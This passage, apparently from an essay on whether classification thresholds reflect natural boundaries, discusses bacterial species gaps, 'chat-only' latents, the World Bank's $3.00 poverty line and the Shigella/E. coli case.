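Testing whether a boundary is natural requires new samples and a second kind of measurement, because sweeping the threshold can't show what caused the gap. Any cut within Jain and colleagues' gap classifies pairs almost identically, whether the gap comes from evolution or from the choice of which bacteria to sequence. The same problem arose with the "chat-only" latents, which looked well separated because of the training penalty.

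A threshold that passes one of these checks may still be unsuitable for another purpose. The $3.00 line shows a robust fall in poverty since 1990, but the World Bank advises against using it to decide who receives help in a particular country. The 95% rule puts *Shigella* and *E. coli* in one species, but doctors still find the separate names useful because *Shigella* causes dysentery and most *E. coli* are harmless.
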